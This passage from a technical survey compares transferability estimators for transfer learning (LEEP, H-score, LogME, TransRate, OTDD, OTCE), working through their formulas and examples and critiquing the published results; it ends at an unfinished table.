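This lower bound fails for the four photographs. Their most probable source labels are dog, dog, cat and cat, which determine the target labels exactly, so H(Y|Z) is 0. The second term is the average of the logarithms of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which is −0.20. LEEP should therefore be at least −0.20, but it is −0.34.

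The proof by Nguyen and colleagues mistakenly uses one symbol for two tables, the soft-count table used in LEEP and the hard-count table used in the conditional entropy. If the soft table replaces the hard one, the first term becomes −0.19 and the lower bound becomes −0.39, which LEEP satisfies. When the source network puts nearly all its probability on one label for every image, the two tables are almost the same and the published bound is close to correct. On unfamiliar images the probability may well be more spread out, and LEEP can then be clearly below the published bound.

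### What LEEP predicted

For their main test, Nguyen and colleagues made 200 target tasks from CIFAR-100, each with 2 to 100 random classes. They used two source networks, an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet and a 20-layer one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For these two sources, the Pearson correlation between LEEP and test accuracy was 0.97 and 0.98 with a new head, and 0.94 and 0.97 after fine-tuning. The varying number of classes probably explains much of this correlation, as it did for conditional entropy.

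In a harder test, every task had five classes with 50 images each. With a new head, the correlations fell to 0.80 for the ImageNet network and 0.74 for the CIFAR-10 network. Flipping 15% of the labels at random reduced the ImageNet correlation to 0.61. On tasks with higher LEEP scores, fine-tuned networks also needed fewer passes through the data to match a network trained from scratch, and outperformed it by a wider margin.

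These tests all concern target task selection. For source model selection, the team compared nine ImageNet networks on CIFAR-100, including four sizes of MobileNet, a design for phones. When only a new head was trained, LEEP predicted accuracy well, and better than conditional entropy, H-score and the network's own ImageNet accuracy. None of these four measures predicted accuracy well after fine-tuning.

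### H-score: how far apart the classes lie

LEEP needs a source network that sorts its inputs into classes, which excludes the many networks trained without labels. H-score works from the features, so any network will do. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, first presented at a conference in 2019, defined it as

H-score(f) = tr( cov(f)⁻¹ · cov(E[f | Y]) )

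Here cov(f) is the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The second covariance matrix is computed the same way, after replacing each image's features with the average for its class. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries.

With a single feature, the H-score is the share of the feature's variance that lies between classes. In the example above, the "dog" probability has a variance of 0.112. Its class averages are 0.85 for wolves and 0.20 for lions, and the variance between them is 0.106, so the H-score is 0.106/0.112 = 0.94. If the wolves had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the lions 0.8 and 0.3, the total variance would be the same, but the class averages would be 0.50 and 0.55 and the H-score about 0.01.

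With several features, the inverse covariance puts them on a common scale and discounts overlap between them, so a second feature that repeats the first adds nothing. The score can't exceed C − 1 for a target with C classes.

Bao and colleagues linked the score to the lowest cross-entropy loss that a new head can reach:

1. They describe the target task by a matrix B with an entry for each label y and input x, P(x, y)/√(P(x)P(y)) − √(P(x)P(y)). Every entry is zero if the inputs carry no information about the labels.
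2. They assume that the inputs of every class follow nearly the same distribution. Minimising the cross-entropy loss is then approximately the same as approximating B by the product of two matrices, one for the features and one for the head.
3. With the features fixed, least squares gives the best head. The error left over is ‖B‖² minus a term that depends on the features.
4. That term, rewritten with covariances, is the H-score. Since ‖B‖² is the same for every source, the source with the highest H-score allows the lowest loss.

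For two classes, the H-score is proportional to the rate at which the probability of confusing them falls as the number of observations grows.

Step 2 makes the strong assumption that an image reveals very little about its label, whereas in most tasks worth transferring to, a good classifier can determine the label from the image. For a target with 100 equally common classes that the images fully determine, the approximation gives a possible loss reduction of 49.5 nats, but no reduction can exceed log 100, or 4.6. The approximation may still rank the sources correctly despite such an error, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. *PACTran* (2022) notes a related drawback, that the H-score is optimal for a least-squares objective, which is rarely used in classification.

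Bao and colleagues tested the H-score on five layers of a 50-layer ImageNet network, using 20,000 images from CIFAR-100. Across the layers, the loss after transfer fell almost linearly as the H-score rose. They also compared their rankings with measured affinities for eight Taskonomy tasks. Six of these tasks output images, so the team reduced the output to 16 colours, treated each pixel as a classification task and averaged the scores.

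The H-score and affinity rankings agree best for the 2D and semantic tasks. In the scores that Bao and colleagues list, the same source has the highest H-score and the highest affinity for five of the eight targets, excluding the network trained on the target itself. Random picks would match for about one target. The three disagreements are all on 3D tasks, and for 3D edges and 3D keypoints the H-score ranks two other networks above the one trained on the target. Each H-score took less than an hour to compute on a desktop computer, while a Taskonomy transfer took 16 GPU-hours on average.

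### When there are more features than images

Nguyen and colleagues compared LEEP with the H-score on 23 sets of tasks. Part of that comparison, for networks with a new head, shows where the H-score fails:

| Target tasks | CIFAR-10 network: LEEP | CIFAR-10 network: H-score | ImageNet network: LEEP | ImageNet network: H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2 to 100 classes, all images | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
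| CIFAR-100, 5 classes, 250 images | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing), 4 classes, 120 images | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100, 2 unequal classes, 180 to 360 images | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| FashionMNIST, 2 unequal classes, 180 to 360 images | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

On small targets, the H-score usually beats LEEP with the CIFAR-10 network but is useless with the ImageNet network. The likely reason is that these targets have more images than the CIFAR-10 network has features (64 in its standard design) but fewer than the ImageNet network has (512 in its standard design).

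A covariance matrix of 512 features estimated from 250 images has no inverse, because 250 points can't vary in 512 independent directions. Bao and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions with no variation. But with so many features, some linear combination of them reproduces any labelling of the 250 images exactly, so the classes look perfectly separated. The H-score therefore equals C − 1, where C is the number of classes, for every source and every set of labels, even random ones. With five classes, every source scores 4, apart from rounding errors.

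The problem fades slowly as images are added. If the labels have nothing to do with the features, the expected H-score for d features and n images is

d(C − 1)/(n − 1)

With 512 features, 1,000 images and five classes, chance alone gives an H-score of about 2, half the maximum. In the Taskonomy test by Bao and colleagues, with 2,048 features, 20,000 images and 16 colours, it gives about 1.5, and their scores for the six image-output targets lie between 1.4 and 2.2. The ranking can still be informative there because all the encoders have the same number of features, so chance adds about the same amount to each source's score. If the networks had different numbers of features, chance would add more to the scores of those with more features.

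Ibrahim and colleagues traced the H-score's poor results in earlier comparisons to this estimation problem. On artificial data with 1,000 features and ten classes, they found that the score from a small sample was about 75 times its true value. Their repair, shrinkage, blends the estimated covariance with a much simpler matrix:

cov_s(f) = (1 − s) · cov(f) + s · v · I

where v is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix, and s is a number between 0 and 1. The repaired score is

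H-score_s(f) = tr( cov_s(f)⁻¹ · (1 − s) · cov(E[f | Y]) )

A statistical formula sets the shrinkage strength s from the data to minimize the expected squared error of the covariance estimate. If two uncorrelated features have estimated variances of 4 and 0.01, the second probably too low by chance, inverting the covariance gives them weights of 0.25 and 100, so the second feature dominates the score. With s = 0.1, the variances become 3.80 and 0.21, and the weights become 0.26 and 4.8.

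On the small CIFAR targets that Ibrahim and colleagues also used to test conditional entropy, shrinkage raised the score's average Pearson correlation with accuracy from about zero to 0.79 over eight tests with a new head. The repaired score and LogME each did best in four of the eight. For networks that classify users of the streaming site Twitch, there were about two users per feature, and the original score already worked. Shrinkage improved it in 10 of 12 tests, but by much smaller amounts.

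Shrinkage alone did not fix the H-score for source model selection. Across nine ImageNet networks with 1,024 to 4,096 features each, the H-score with shrinkage had a correlation of only 0.02 with accuracy on CIFAR-100. Randomly projecting every network's features to 128 dimensions raised the correlation to 0.86, slightly above LEEP's 0.84 and well above LogME's 0.71. The repair therefore also needs random projection when the candidate networks have different designs. *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (2025) still uses the H-score to measure transferability, partly for its theory and partly because the score needs no source data.

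### LogME: averaging over all possible heads

A more direct way to score features would be to fit a linear head and see how well it does, but a head fitted to few images overfits them. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, avoid choosing a head at all. They compute the evidence, which is the probability of the labels averaged over every possible head:

p(y | F) = ∫ p(w) · p(y | F, w) dw

F is the table of features, with a row for each of n images and a column for each of D features, and w holds the head's weights. Each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/α. Each label is wᵀf plus normal noise with variance 1/β, where f is the image's feature vector. If the features fit the labels only at one precise setting of the weights, that setting contributes little to the average over weights, so the features score poorly.

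For normal distributions the integral has an exact solution:

log p(y | F) = (n/2) log β + (D/2) log α − (n/2) log 2π − (β/2)‖Fm − y‖² − (α/2)‖m‖² − ½ log|A|

with A = αI + βFᵀF and m = βA⁻¹Fᵀy, the average head after seeing the labels. The term with ‖Fm − y‖² penalises a poor fit, and the one with ‖m‖² penalises large weights. The last term, taken together with (D/2) log α, penalises features that leave the model with many finely tuned directions.

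The score depends on α and β, and LogME, the logarithm of the maximum evidence, uses the values that make the evidence highest. Starting from α = β = 1, the algorithm computes A and m and then updates

γ = Σ βσᵢ/(α + βσᵢ), α ← γ/‖m‖², β ← (n − γ)/‖Fm − y‖²

where the σᵢ are the eigenvalues of FᵀF. The quantity γ is roughly the number of directions in the features that the labels have pinned down. You and colleagues found that three rounds were enough in practice. They divide the result by n and, for classification, repeat the calculation for each class with labels of 1 and 0, and average.

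With the "dog" probabilities as the single feature and wolves labelled 1, the pair (α, β) goes from (1, 1) to (1.37, 8.0), (0.92, 20.2) and (0.86, 22.1), then hardly changes. The log evidence per photograph is −0.34, which matches the LEEP score only by coincidence. If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.3 for the wolves and 0.8 and 0.1 for the lions, the log evidence per photograph is −1.02. Evidence is a probability density, so LogME can be positive, and on real data it often is.

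LogME treats a 0-or-1 label as a number with normal noise, which is a poor model of classification but makes the integral solvable. Like the H-score, it relies on least squares. To handle small samples, the H-score uses shrinkage, which sets its correction from the features alone, while LogME sets α and β from the features and labels together.

A direct implementation of LogME inverts A for every class in every round. With 1,000 features, 10,000 images and 1,000 classes, that takes about 10¹³ operations, which You and colleagues say is comparable to fine-tuning. They decompose FᵀF once and reuse the result, which cuts the number of operations to about 2 × 10¹⁰. For a ResNet-50 and a dataset of aircraft photographs, fine-tuning with a search over training settings took 161,000 seconds, or nearly two days. LogME took 50 seconds, 37 of them spent computing the features. In a test by Ibrahim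 and colleagues with 500 images, 1,000 features and 50 classes, the repaired H-score took 36 milliseconds and LogME 185, but with 5,000 features they took nearly the same time.

Kaichao You and colleagues fine-tuned ten ImageNet networks on nine classification datasets, trying 49 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and compared the resulting accuracies with the scores. LogME had a higher weighted Kendall correlation than LEEP on all nine datasets, and a higher one than conditional entropy on seven. LogME's lowest correlation was about 0.5, and most were 0.7 or 0.8. On the texture dataset, LEEP and conditional entropy had negative correlations, perhaps because ImageNet's classes are objects and have little to do with textures.

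They read a correlation of 0.5 as a 75% chance that the higher-scoring of two networks transfers better. That conversion holds for plain Kendall correlation but not for the weighted version. Among the five sources ranked in the first section, the estimator that swapped the top two put 90% of the pairs in the right order, but its weighted correlation of 0.67 would convert to 83%.

Because LogME needs only features and numerical labels, the team could test it where LEEP does not apply:

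- Ten ImageNet networks had to predict the size, angle and position of simple shapes. The weighted correlation with the negative of the error was 0.84.
- Four networks trained without labels came out in exactly the right order on the aircraft photographs, which a random ranking achieves one time in 24.
- Up to eight language models were ranked on seven text-classification tasks, and the order was perfect on three of them.

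### Variants of the three scores

Most later estimators keep the single pass over the target data and change what they compute from it.

- **N-LEEP**, from *Ranking Neural Checkpoints* (2020), compresses the features, groups them with a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the target images, and uses the probability of belonging to each group in place of LEEP's source-label probabilities, so it also works for networks trained without labels.
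- **TransRate**, from *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation*, estimates the mutual information between features and labels as the number of bits needed to encode all the features minus the average number needed within each class.
- **GBC**, the Gaussian Bhattacharyya coefficient, fits a normal distribution to each class's features and penalises the overlap between every pair of classes.
- **SFDA**, self-challenging Fisher discriminant analysis, first projects the features into a space that separates the classes better, as fine-tuning would, and then makes the hard examples harder before scoring them.
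- **NCTI**, the neural collapse transferability index, measures how close the features already are to the pattern that a fully trained classifier reaches, in which each class shrinks to a point and the points are evenly spaced.

TransRate encodes a table Z of n feature lists, each of length d, at a cost of

R(Z) = ½ log det( I + ZZᵀ/(nε) )

where ε is the error allowed in the encoding. Its paper proves that the log-likelihood of the best head lies approximately between TransRate − H(Y) − H(Z) and TransRate − H(Y), where H(Z) is the entropy of the features after rounding. The upper limit is the informative one. H(Z) grows without limit as the rounding gets finer, so the lower limit guarantees very little for continuous features.

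### Regression targets

LEEP has no direct equivalent when the target is a number, such as the position of a bird's beak in a photograph, because step 2 counts labels. LogME applies unchanged, and TransRate can divide the numbers into bins. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Transferability Estimation for Regression Tasks*, proposed something plainer, which is to fit a linear regression on the frozen features and take its error as the score:

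Linear MSE = −min over A and b of { (1/n) Σ ‖yᵢ − A·w(xᵢ) − b‖² + λ‖A‖² }

MSE stands for mean squared error, w(xᵢ) is the feature list, and λ sets a penalty on large coefficients. A second score, Label MSE, replaces the features with the source network's outputs, which are usually far fewer. If both tasks label the same images, the true source labels can replace the outputs, and no network is needed, as with conditional entropy.

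They prove that the expected performance of the transferred network is, with high probability, at least Label MSE minus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of images. That term also includes a factor equal to the network's width raised to twice its depth. For ten layers of 100 units this factor is 10⁴⁰, so no realistic dataset would make the guarantee useful.

The evidence for these scores is therefore experimental. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues trained a 34-layer network for each of 17 body points on monkeys and transferred it to each of 15 points on birds, 255 transfers in all. With a new head, the Pearson correlation with the negative test error was 0.995 for Linear MSE with λ = 1, 0.969 for LogME and 0.121 for TransRate. For transfers between points on the same bird images, the correlations were 0.960, 0.890 and 0.029, respectively.

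Linear MSE nearly measures what it predicts, because fitting a linear regression on frozen features is almost the same as training a new head on them. When the head has one layer and λ is 0, Linear MSE equals the head's error on the training images. This is a reason to use it when the engineer plans to train only a head. Linear MSE's advantage over LogME was smaller for choosing a source than for ordering all the pairs. For the 15 bird points, LogME picked the best source 11 times and Linear MSE 10 times, and each one's choice was among the best three at least 12 times.

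### What frozen features reveal about fine-tuning

All these scores evaluate the network before it is trained on the target, but engineers often fine-tune every layer. If training works properly, LEEP is still a lower bound on the final log-likelihood on the training images, because fine-tuning can start from the frozen features with the best head on top. A high LEEP score therefore rules out a poor fit to those images. A network with a low score may still fine-tune well, because unsuitable features can adapt quickly, and a score computed on frozen features cannot distinguish networks that adapt well from those that don't.

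Nguyen and colleagues found that the effect of fine-tuning on LEEP's correlation with accuracy depended on the source network. On five-class CIFAR-100 tasks, the correlation fell from 0.80 with a new head to 0.76 after fine-tuning for the ImageNet network, and from 0.74 to 0.40 for the smaller CIFAR-10 network. They suggest that the scores failed to rank the nine ImageNet networks after fine-tuning because the networks differed in design and size, which none of the scores takes into account. The LogME results point the other way, since its correlations of 0.5 and above were with the fine-tuned accuracy of ten networks of varied design.

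Nguyen, Tran and colleagues varied only the amount of retraining. The table gives each score's correlation with the negative test error.

| Transfer | Score | New head only | Last block and head | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys to birds | Linear MSE | 0.995 | 0.885 | 0.869 |
| | LogME | 0.969 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| Between points on monkeys | Linear MSE | 0.975 | 0.801 | 0.761 |
| | LogME | 0.695 | 0.446 | 0.403 |
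| Between points on birds | Linear MSE | 0.960 | 0.619 | 0.082 |
| | LogME | 0.890 | 0.560 | 0.100 |

Every row falls from left to right, and on the bird images the scores have no predictive value once training changes the whole network. The amount of target data doesn't explain this, because the monkey set has almost seven times as many training images and its correlations stayed much higher. Even where the correlations stay high, much of the effect may come from some body points being easier to locate than others, whatever the source model.

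When only part of a network is retrained, the last frozen layer is a natural place to compute the score. Ibrahim and colleagues computed the repaired H-score there for nine ImageNet networks and found a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on CIFAR-100, although LEEP reached 0.98 using the networks' original outputs. Full fine-tuning leaves no layer frozen. Kaichao You and colleagues say it would be better to measure the features after fine-tuning, but leave open how to estimate them without fine-tuning.

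## Optimal transport: measuring the distance between two datasets

LEEP, H-score and LogME rate a source network by its response to the target data. Another approach compares the two datasets directly, without training a network on either. Optimal transport measures how far the points of one dataset would have to move to turn into the other, and researchers hope that transfer works better between datasets that are closer by this measure.

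### The cheapest way to move a set of points

Suppose a source dataset consists of the numbers 0 and 4, and a target dataset of the numbers 1 and 5. Each source point holds half of the source's mass, and each target point must receive half. The cost of moving mass is the amount moved times the squared distance. One plan moves 0 to 1 and 4 to 5, for a total cost of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Another moves 0 to 5 and 4 to 1, for a total cost of ½ × 25 + ½ × 9 = 17. A plan may also split a point's mass between several destinations.

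A plan of this kind is a table π, called a coupling, whose entry πᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from source point i to target point j. The optimal transport cost is

OT = min Σ Cᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit of mass from i to j. Each row of the table must add up to the mass of its source point, and each column to the mass of its target point. When the cost is the squared distance, the square root of OT is the Wasserstein distance (of order 2).

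The time needed to find the exact optimum grows with roughly the cube of the number of points. Entropy regularisation gives up some precision for speed by adding a penalty on couplings that are too sharp:

minimise Σ Cᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ + ε Σ πᵢⱼ log( πᵢⱼ / (aᵢbⱼ) )

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the masses of the points, and ε sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when every source point spreads its mass over all the target points in proportion to their masses. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this problem by rescaling a table:

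1. Compute Kᵢⱼ = exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), which is large where moving is cheap, and start with every vⱼ equal to 1.
2. Rescale the rows so that they have the right totals: u ← a/(Kv).
3. Rescale the columns in the same way: v ← b/(Kᵀu). This upsets the rows a little.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until rows and columns are both right. The coupling is πᵢⱼ = uᵢKᵢⱼvⱼ.

For the four points above with ε = 10, the first round sends 0.37 of the mass from 0 to 1, 0.05 from 0 to 5, 0.13 from 4 to 1 and 0.45 from 4 to 5. Each column then sums to 0.5, but the rows sum to 0.43 and 0.57 instead of 0.5. Further rounds converge to 0.416 for each of the moves 0 to 1 and 4 to 5, and 0.084 for each of the crossed moves, 0 to 5 and 4 to 1. The resulting transport cost is 3.7, compared with 1 for the exact optimum. With ε = 1, the crossed moves get almost no mass and the cost is 1 again.

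### Giving labels a distance

So far the points have no labels, and a distance that ignores labels can't tell two tasks apart if they use the same inputs. The difficulty is that labels such as "car" and "dog" have no obvious distance between them. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, solved this by representing each label by the distribution of the inputs that carry it. The distance between two labels is then the Wasserstein distance between their two clouds of inputs. The cost of moving one labelled point onto another adds the two parts:

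cost = (distance between the inputs)² + (Wasserstein distance between the labels' distributions)²

The coupling that minimizes this cost gives the optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD). OTDD does not use the names of the labels, so the two datasets can have entirely different label sets.

Suppose each point in the example belongs to a different class, and the inputs of each class are normally distributed with a mean equal to that point. The source classes then have means 0 and 4, and the target classes have means 1 and 5. The standard deviation is 2 for the target class with mean 5 and 1 for the other three classes. For normal distributions in one dimension, the squared Wasserstein distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

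| Move | Squared input distance | Squared label distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 2 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 3 |
| 0 to 5 | 25 | 25 + 1 | 51 |
| 4 to 1 | 9 | 9 + 0 | 18 |

The natural plan has a transport cost of ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 and the crossed plan has a cost of 34.5, so the minimum is 2.5. Strictly, the distance is the square root of this, 1.58. The published formula omits the root, which doesn't change the ranking of sources.

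The label term matters most when two tasks share inputs. Take the numbers 0, 1, 10 and 11, with a source task that separates small numbers from large ones and a target task that separates even from odd. Without labels, the best coupling leaves every number in place, and the squared distance between the datasets is 0. With labels, the distance between classes also counts. The class "small" contains 0 and 1 and the class "even" contains 0 and 10, so the squared distance between these two classes is 40.5. The best coupling still leaves every number in place, but the squared distance between the datasets is now 45.5.

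Alvarez-Melis and Fusi proved that OTDD is a metric. It is symmetric, it is zero only for datasets with the same inputs and the same label distributions, and the distance between two datasets never exceeds the sum of their distances to a third.

### The Gaussian shortcut

Computing OTDD exactly means solving a small transport problem for each pair of labels before solving the large one. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi's shortcut is to treat each label's inputs as a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The squared Wasserstein distance between two such distributions has a closed form:

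W² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ )

This can only underestimate the true distance. In one dimension, the expected squared distance between paired points X and X′ is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂² − 2 cov(X, X′)

and the covariance of X and X′ can't exceed σ₁σ₂. No pairing can therefore cost less than (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². Two normal distributions always reach this minimum, but distributions of other shapes may not. The same holds in many dimensions, by a bound that the mathematician Matthias Gelbrich published in 1990. Since every label distance comes out equal or smaller, so does the cost of every coupling, and hence the distance between the datasets.

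The shortcut can underestimate the distance so much that it returns 0 for two different classes. For example, if one class has half its inputs at −1 and half at 1, and another has an eighth at −2, an eighth at 2 and the rest at 0, both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shortcut therefore puts them at distance 0, while the true distance is 1. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi also give an upper bound on OTDD, but a NeurIPS 2020 reviewer pointed out that nothing limits the gap between the two bounds, so they don't justify the approximation.

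The running time has two parts. For datasets of n and m points, with p and q classes, d features and at most k points in a class, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi proved these worst-case growth rates:

| Step | Exact labels | Gaussian labels |
|---|---|---|
| Computing all the costs | nm(d + k³ log k + dk²) | nmd + pqd³ + d²k(p + q) |
| Solving the large problem to accuracy τ | nm log(max(n, m))/τ³ | the same |

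If class sizes grow with the dataset, the running time of the exact version's first step grows as n⁵ log n, which they call prohibitive for large datasets, and the Gaussian version's as n²d + d³. The n⁵ figure is pessimistic because it assumes a new label problem for every pair of points, while their program solves one for each pair of classes and stores the answer. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the running time of this approach as c²k³ log k for c classes, plus a small term for the features.

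The Gaussian version is slow when the data have many dimensions, because its matrix square roots take on the order of d³ operations for each pair of classes. For small images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, d³ is about 5 × 10⁸. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it is about 3 × 10¹⁵. On samples of MNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits, the exact version was faster when the samples were small. The Gaussian distance stayed very close to the exact one, particularly as the samples grew.

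### Tests on digits, altered images and text

In the main test, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi used five datasets of small grey images: MNIST (digits), USPS (also digits, but far fewer images), EMNIST (letters), KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They trained LeNet-5, a small network with two convolutional layers and three others, on a source dataset. They then froze the convolutional layers and retrained the other three on the target dataset, ten times for each pair with different random seeds.

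The distance gave sensible matches without using the meanings of the labels. Most of the mass in the coupling between MNIST and USPS linked identical digits, although the zeros in USPS were unusually far from every MNIST digit. The letters of EMNIST were closer to MNIST than USPS was, and EMNIST was also the best source for transfer to MNIST.

To measure transferability they give the formula

T = 100 × (error after transfer − error without the source) / (error without the source)

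If transfer reduces the error from 4% to 3%, the formula gives T = −25. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi nevertheless describe T as the relative decrease in error, which would be +25, and label their plots "relative drop in test error". By the formula, nearby sources should have the lowest T, so a good distance would correlate positively with T. The plots show negative correlations, which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi interpret as evidence that nearby datasets transfer better, so the plotted quantity must have the opposite sign to the formula. One plot also has an axis that runs to 150%, although an error can't fall by more than 100%. Wide error bars or a different divisor may explain that.

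With the sign that the text implies, negative correlations mean that transfer helps more when the datasets are closer:

| Source and target | Network | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digit, letter and clothing collections | LeNet-5 | −0.59 | 0.02 |
| Altered copies of MNIST to USPS | LeNet-5 | −0.85 | 0.001 |
| Altered copies of Tiny-ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | −0.74 | 0.01 |
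| Pairs of text collections | BERT | −0.59 | 0.00004 |

The first row covers 16 pairs, with USPS only as a target. The pairs are not independent, because each dataset appears in several of them, so the evidence is weaker than p = 0.02 suggests. A NeurIPS reviewer objected to calling the digit result strong.

The second and third rows test data augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied or more like the target. The team tested 11 versions of MNIST, including cropped copies and copies rotated by 30 to 180 degrees. Cropping brought MNIST closer to USPS and improved transfer, while most rotations did the opposite. For Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, they varied brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. Accuracies on CIFAR-10 differed by only about two points, so even a perfect ranking would have helped little. The team discarded cases where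 accuracy varied too much between runs, but did not give the threshold.

The text test used seven datasets of news articles, encyclopedia entries, product reviews and questions, which make 42 ordered source-target pairs. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, turned each sentence into 768 numbers, and OTDD compared the datasets in that space. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi then trained BERT on a full source dataset and afterwards on the target, with only 100 examples per target class. Adding a source often gave much worse results than training BERT on the target alone. They take this as a sign that the wrong source can destroy useful features. For many of these targets, using no extra source would have been best. A distance can rank the seven datasets, but it doesn't provide a threshold beyond which a source starts to do harm.

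The NeurIPS reviewers mainly objected to the lack of simpler methods for comparison, and the meta-review made adding them a condition of acceptance. The final paper compares OTDD with reduced versions of itself, and Alvarez-Melis and Fusi conclude that the input term, the label term and the covariances are all crucial to the correlation on the digit collections. According to one reviewer, however, they had said in an earlier reply that removing the input term did not change the correlation. The input term plausibly adds little, since the label term already contains the positions of the inputs.

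### What the distance leaves out

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi deliberately left out the loss function and the type of network so that the distance would describe only the data. As with Task2Vec, any two networks trained on the same source data therefore get the same score. OTDD can help someone choose a source dataset, but it can't help them choose among the many networks trained on ImageNet.

The distance is also the same in both directions. MNIST has 60,000 training images and USPS has 7,291, but MNIST is as far from USPS as USPS is from MNIST. Dataset size hardly affects the distance, because each dataset's points share a total mass of 1. A random tenth of the source would be nearly as far from the target as the whole source, though a network trained on it would usually perform worse. The number of labelled target examples also hardly affects the distance, although it largely determines how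 much any source can help.

The distance between two datasets depends on how their examples are represented as points. Suppose one source lies 1 unit from the target along the first feature and another lies 2 units away along the second. The first source is closer, but if the first feature is recorded in a unit a third as large, its distance becomes 3 and the order reverses. With raw pixels, moving a digit a few pixels sideways can change the distance a lot without changing the digit. Using features from a pretrained network such as BERT avoids some of this, but makes the method depend on a model. The two datasets must also have the same number of features. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi suggest that a related distance, Gromov-Wasserstein, could remove this restriction because it only compares distances within one dataset with distances within the other.

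OTDD adds the input term and the label term without weighting them, which is another arbitrary choice. Reviewers asked whether one term might be much larger than the other and suggested a weight to balance them.

### OTCE: conditional entropy from a coupling

OTDD keeps the cost of the best coupling and throws the coupling away. Yang Tan, Yang Li and Shao-Lun Huang realised that the coupling also solves a problem with conditional entropy, which requires two sets of labels for the same inputs. If the coupling matches a source photograph of a dog with a target photograph of a wolf, that pair can count as one input with two labels. Their estimator is optimal transport based conditional entropy, introduced by Tan, Li and Huang (2021), in *OTCE*. It has four steps:

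1. Run the source and target images through the source network and record the features.
2. Find the entropy-regularised coupling between the two sets of features, with squared distance as the cost. The cost of this coupling is the domain difference, W_D.
3. Add up the mass that moves from each source label to each target label, P̂(y_s, y_t) = Σ πᵢⱼ over the pairs with those labels. The conditional entropy of this table is the task difference, W_T = H(Y_t | Y_s).
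4. Combine the two: OTCE = λ₁W_D + λ₂W_T + b.

Suppose the coupling moves 0.40 of the mass from dogs to wolves, 0.10 from dogs to lions, 0.05 from cats to wolves and 0.45 from cats to lions. These are the proportions in the first example for conditional entropy, so W_T is again 0.41 nats. OTCE uses the score from the theorem by Tran and colleagues, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply because coupled images are only similar, not identical.

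The regularisation changes the conditional entropy of the labels as well as the transport cost. If each of the four numbers at the start of this section has its own label, the exact coupling gives a conditional entropy of 0. The blurred coupling with ε = 10 gives 0.45, about two-thirds of the 0.69 that unrelated labels would give. OTCE uses ε = 0.1, and how much this blurs the matches depends on the scale of the network's features.

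Tan, Li and Huang tested the score on images of the same kinds of objects in different styles. They used clipart, paintings, quick line drawings, real photographs and sketches from DomainNet, which has 345 categories. They also used product photographs and pictures from two kinds of camera from Office31, which has 31 categories of office objects. They trained one 18-layer network for each of these eight styles, on a random set of categories. For each network, they then made 100 target tasks from each of the other styles in the same collection and trained a new head for each task, for 2,600 transfers in total. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with accuracy. Its second column uses only the conditional entropy from step 3, with the sign reversed.

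| Target tasks | OTCE | Coupling's conditional entropy alone | LEEP | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 categories (Office31: 10 to 31) | 0.926 | 0.906 | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| 50 categories each, DomainNet only | 0.579 | 0.542 | 0.431 | 0.418 |
| 10 images per category | 0.907 | 0.891 | 0.851 | 0.819 |

The top row is easy for all four methods because the number of categories varies, and tasks with more categories are harder. With the number fixed at 50, OTCE's lead is larger but its correlation is much lower. When the team fine-tuned the whole network on ten images per category, OTCE's correlation on DomainNet was between 0.66 and 0.85, higher than LEEP's for every source.

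### The price of setting the weights

Tan, Li and Huang fitted the weights λ₁ and λ₂ and the constant b by least squares to the transfer accuracy they measured on some of the target tasks, called auxiliary tasks. Their main experiments used a tenth of the target tasks for this, though three tasks are enough in principle. Fixing both weights at −0.5 made the score less reliable. The fitted weights varied irregularly from one setting to another, so they can't be reused on a new problem. Ding and colleagues call this reliance on auxiliary tasks a fundamental drawback.

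It also makes the comparison with LEEP and NCE uneven, because neither uses measured transfers. Tan and colleagues note in their supplement that the domain difference hardly changes among target tasks of the same style. The tests pool target tasks from several styles, so the domain difference probably mostly identifies the target's style, and its fitted weight then reflects how hard that style is for the source.

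The source model selection test shows how much this can matter. Each target task had four candidate networks, each trained on one of the other four DomainNet styles. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which each score picked the best network, which random choice would do 25% of the time.

| Target style | LEEP | NCE | OTCE |
|---|---|---|---|
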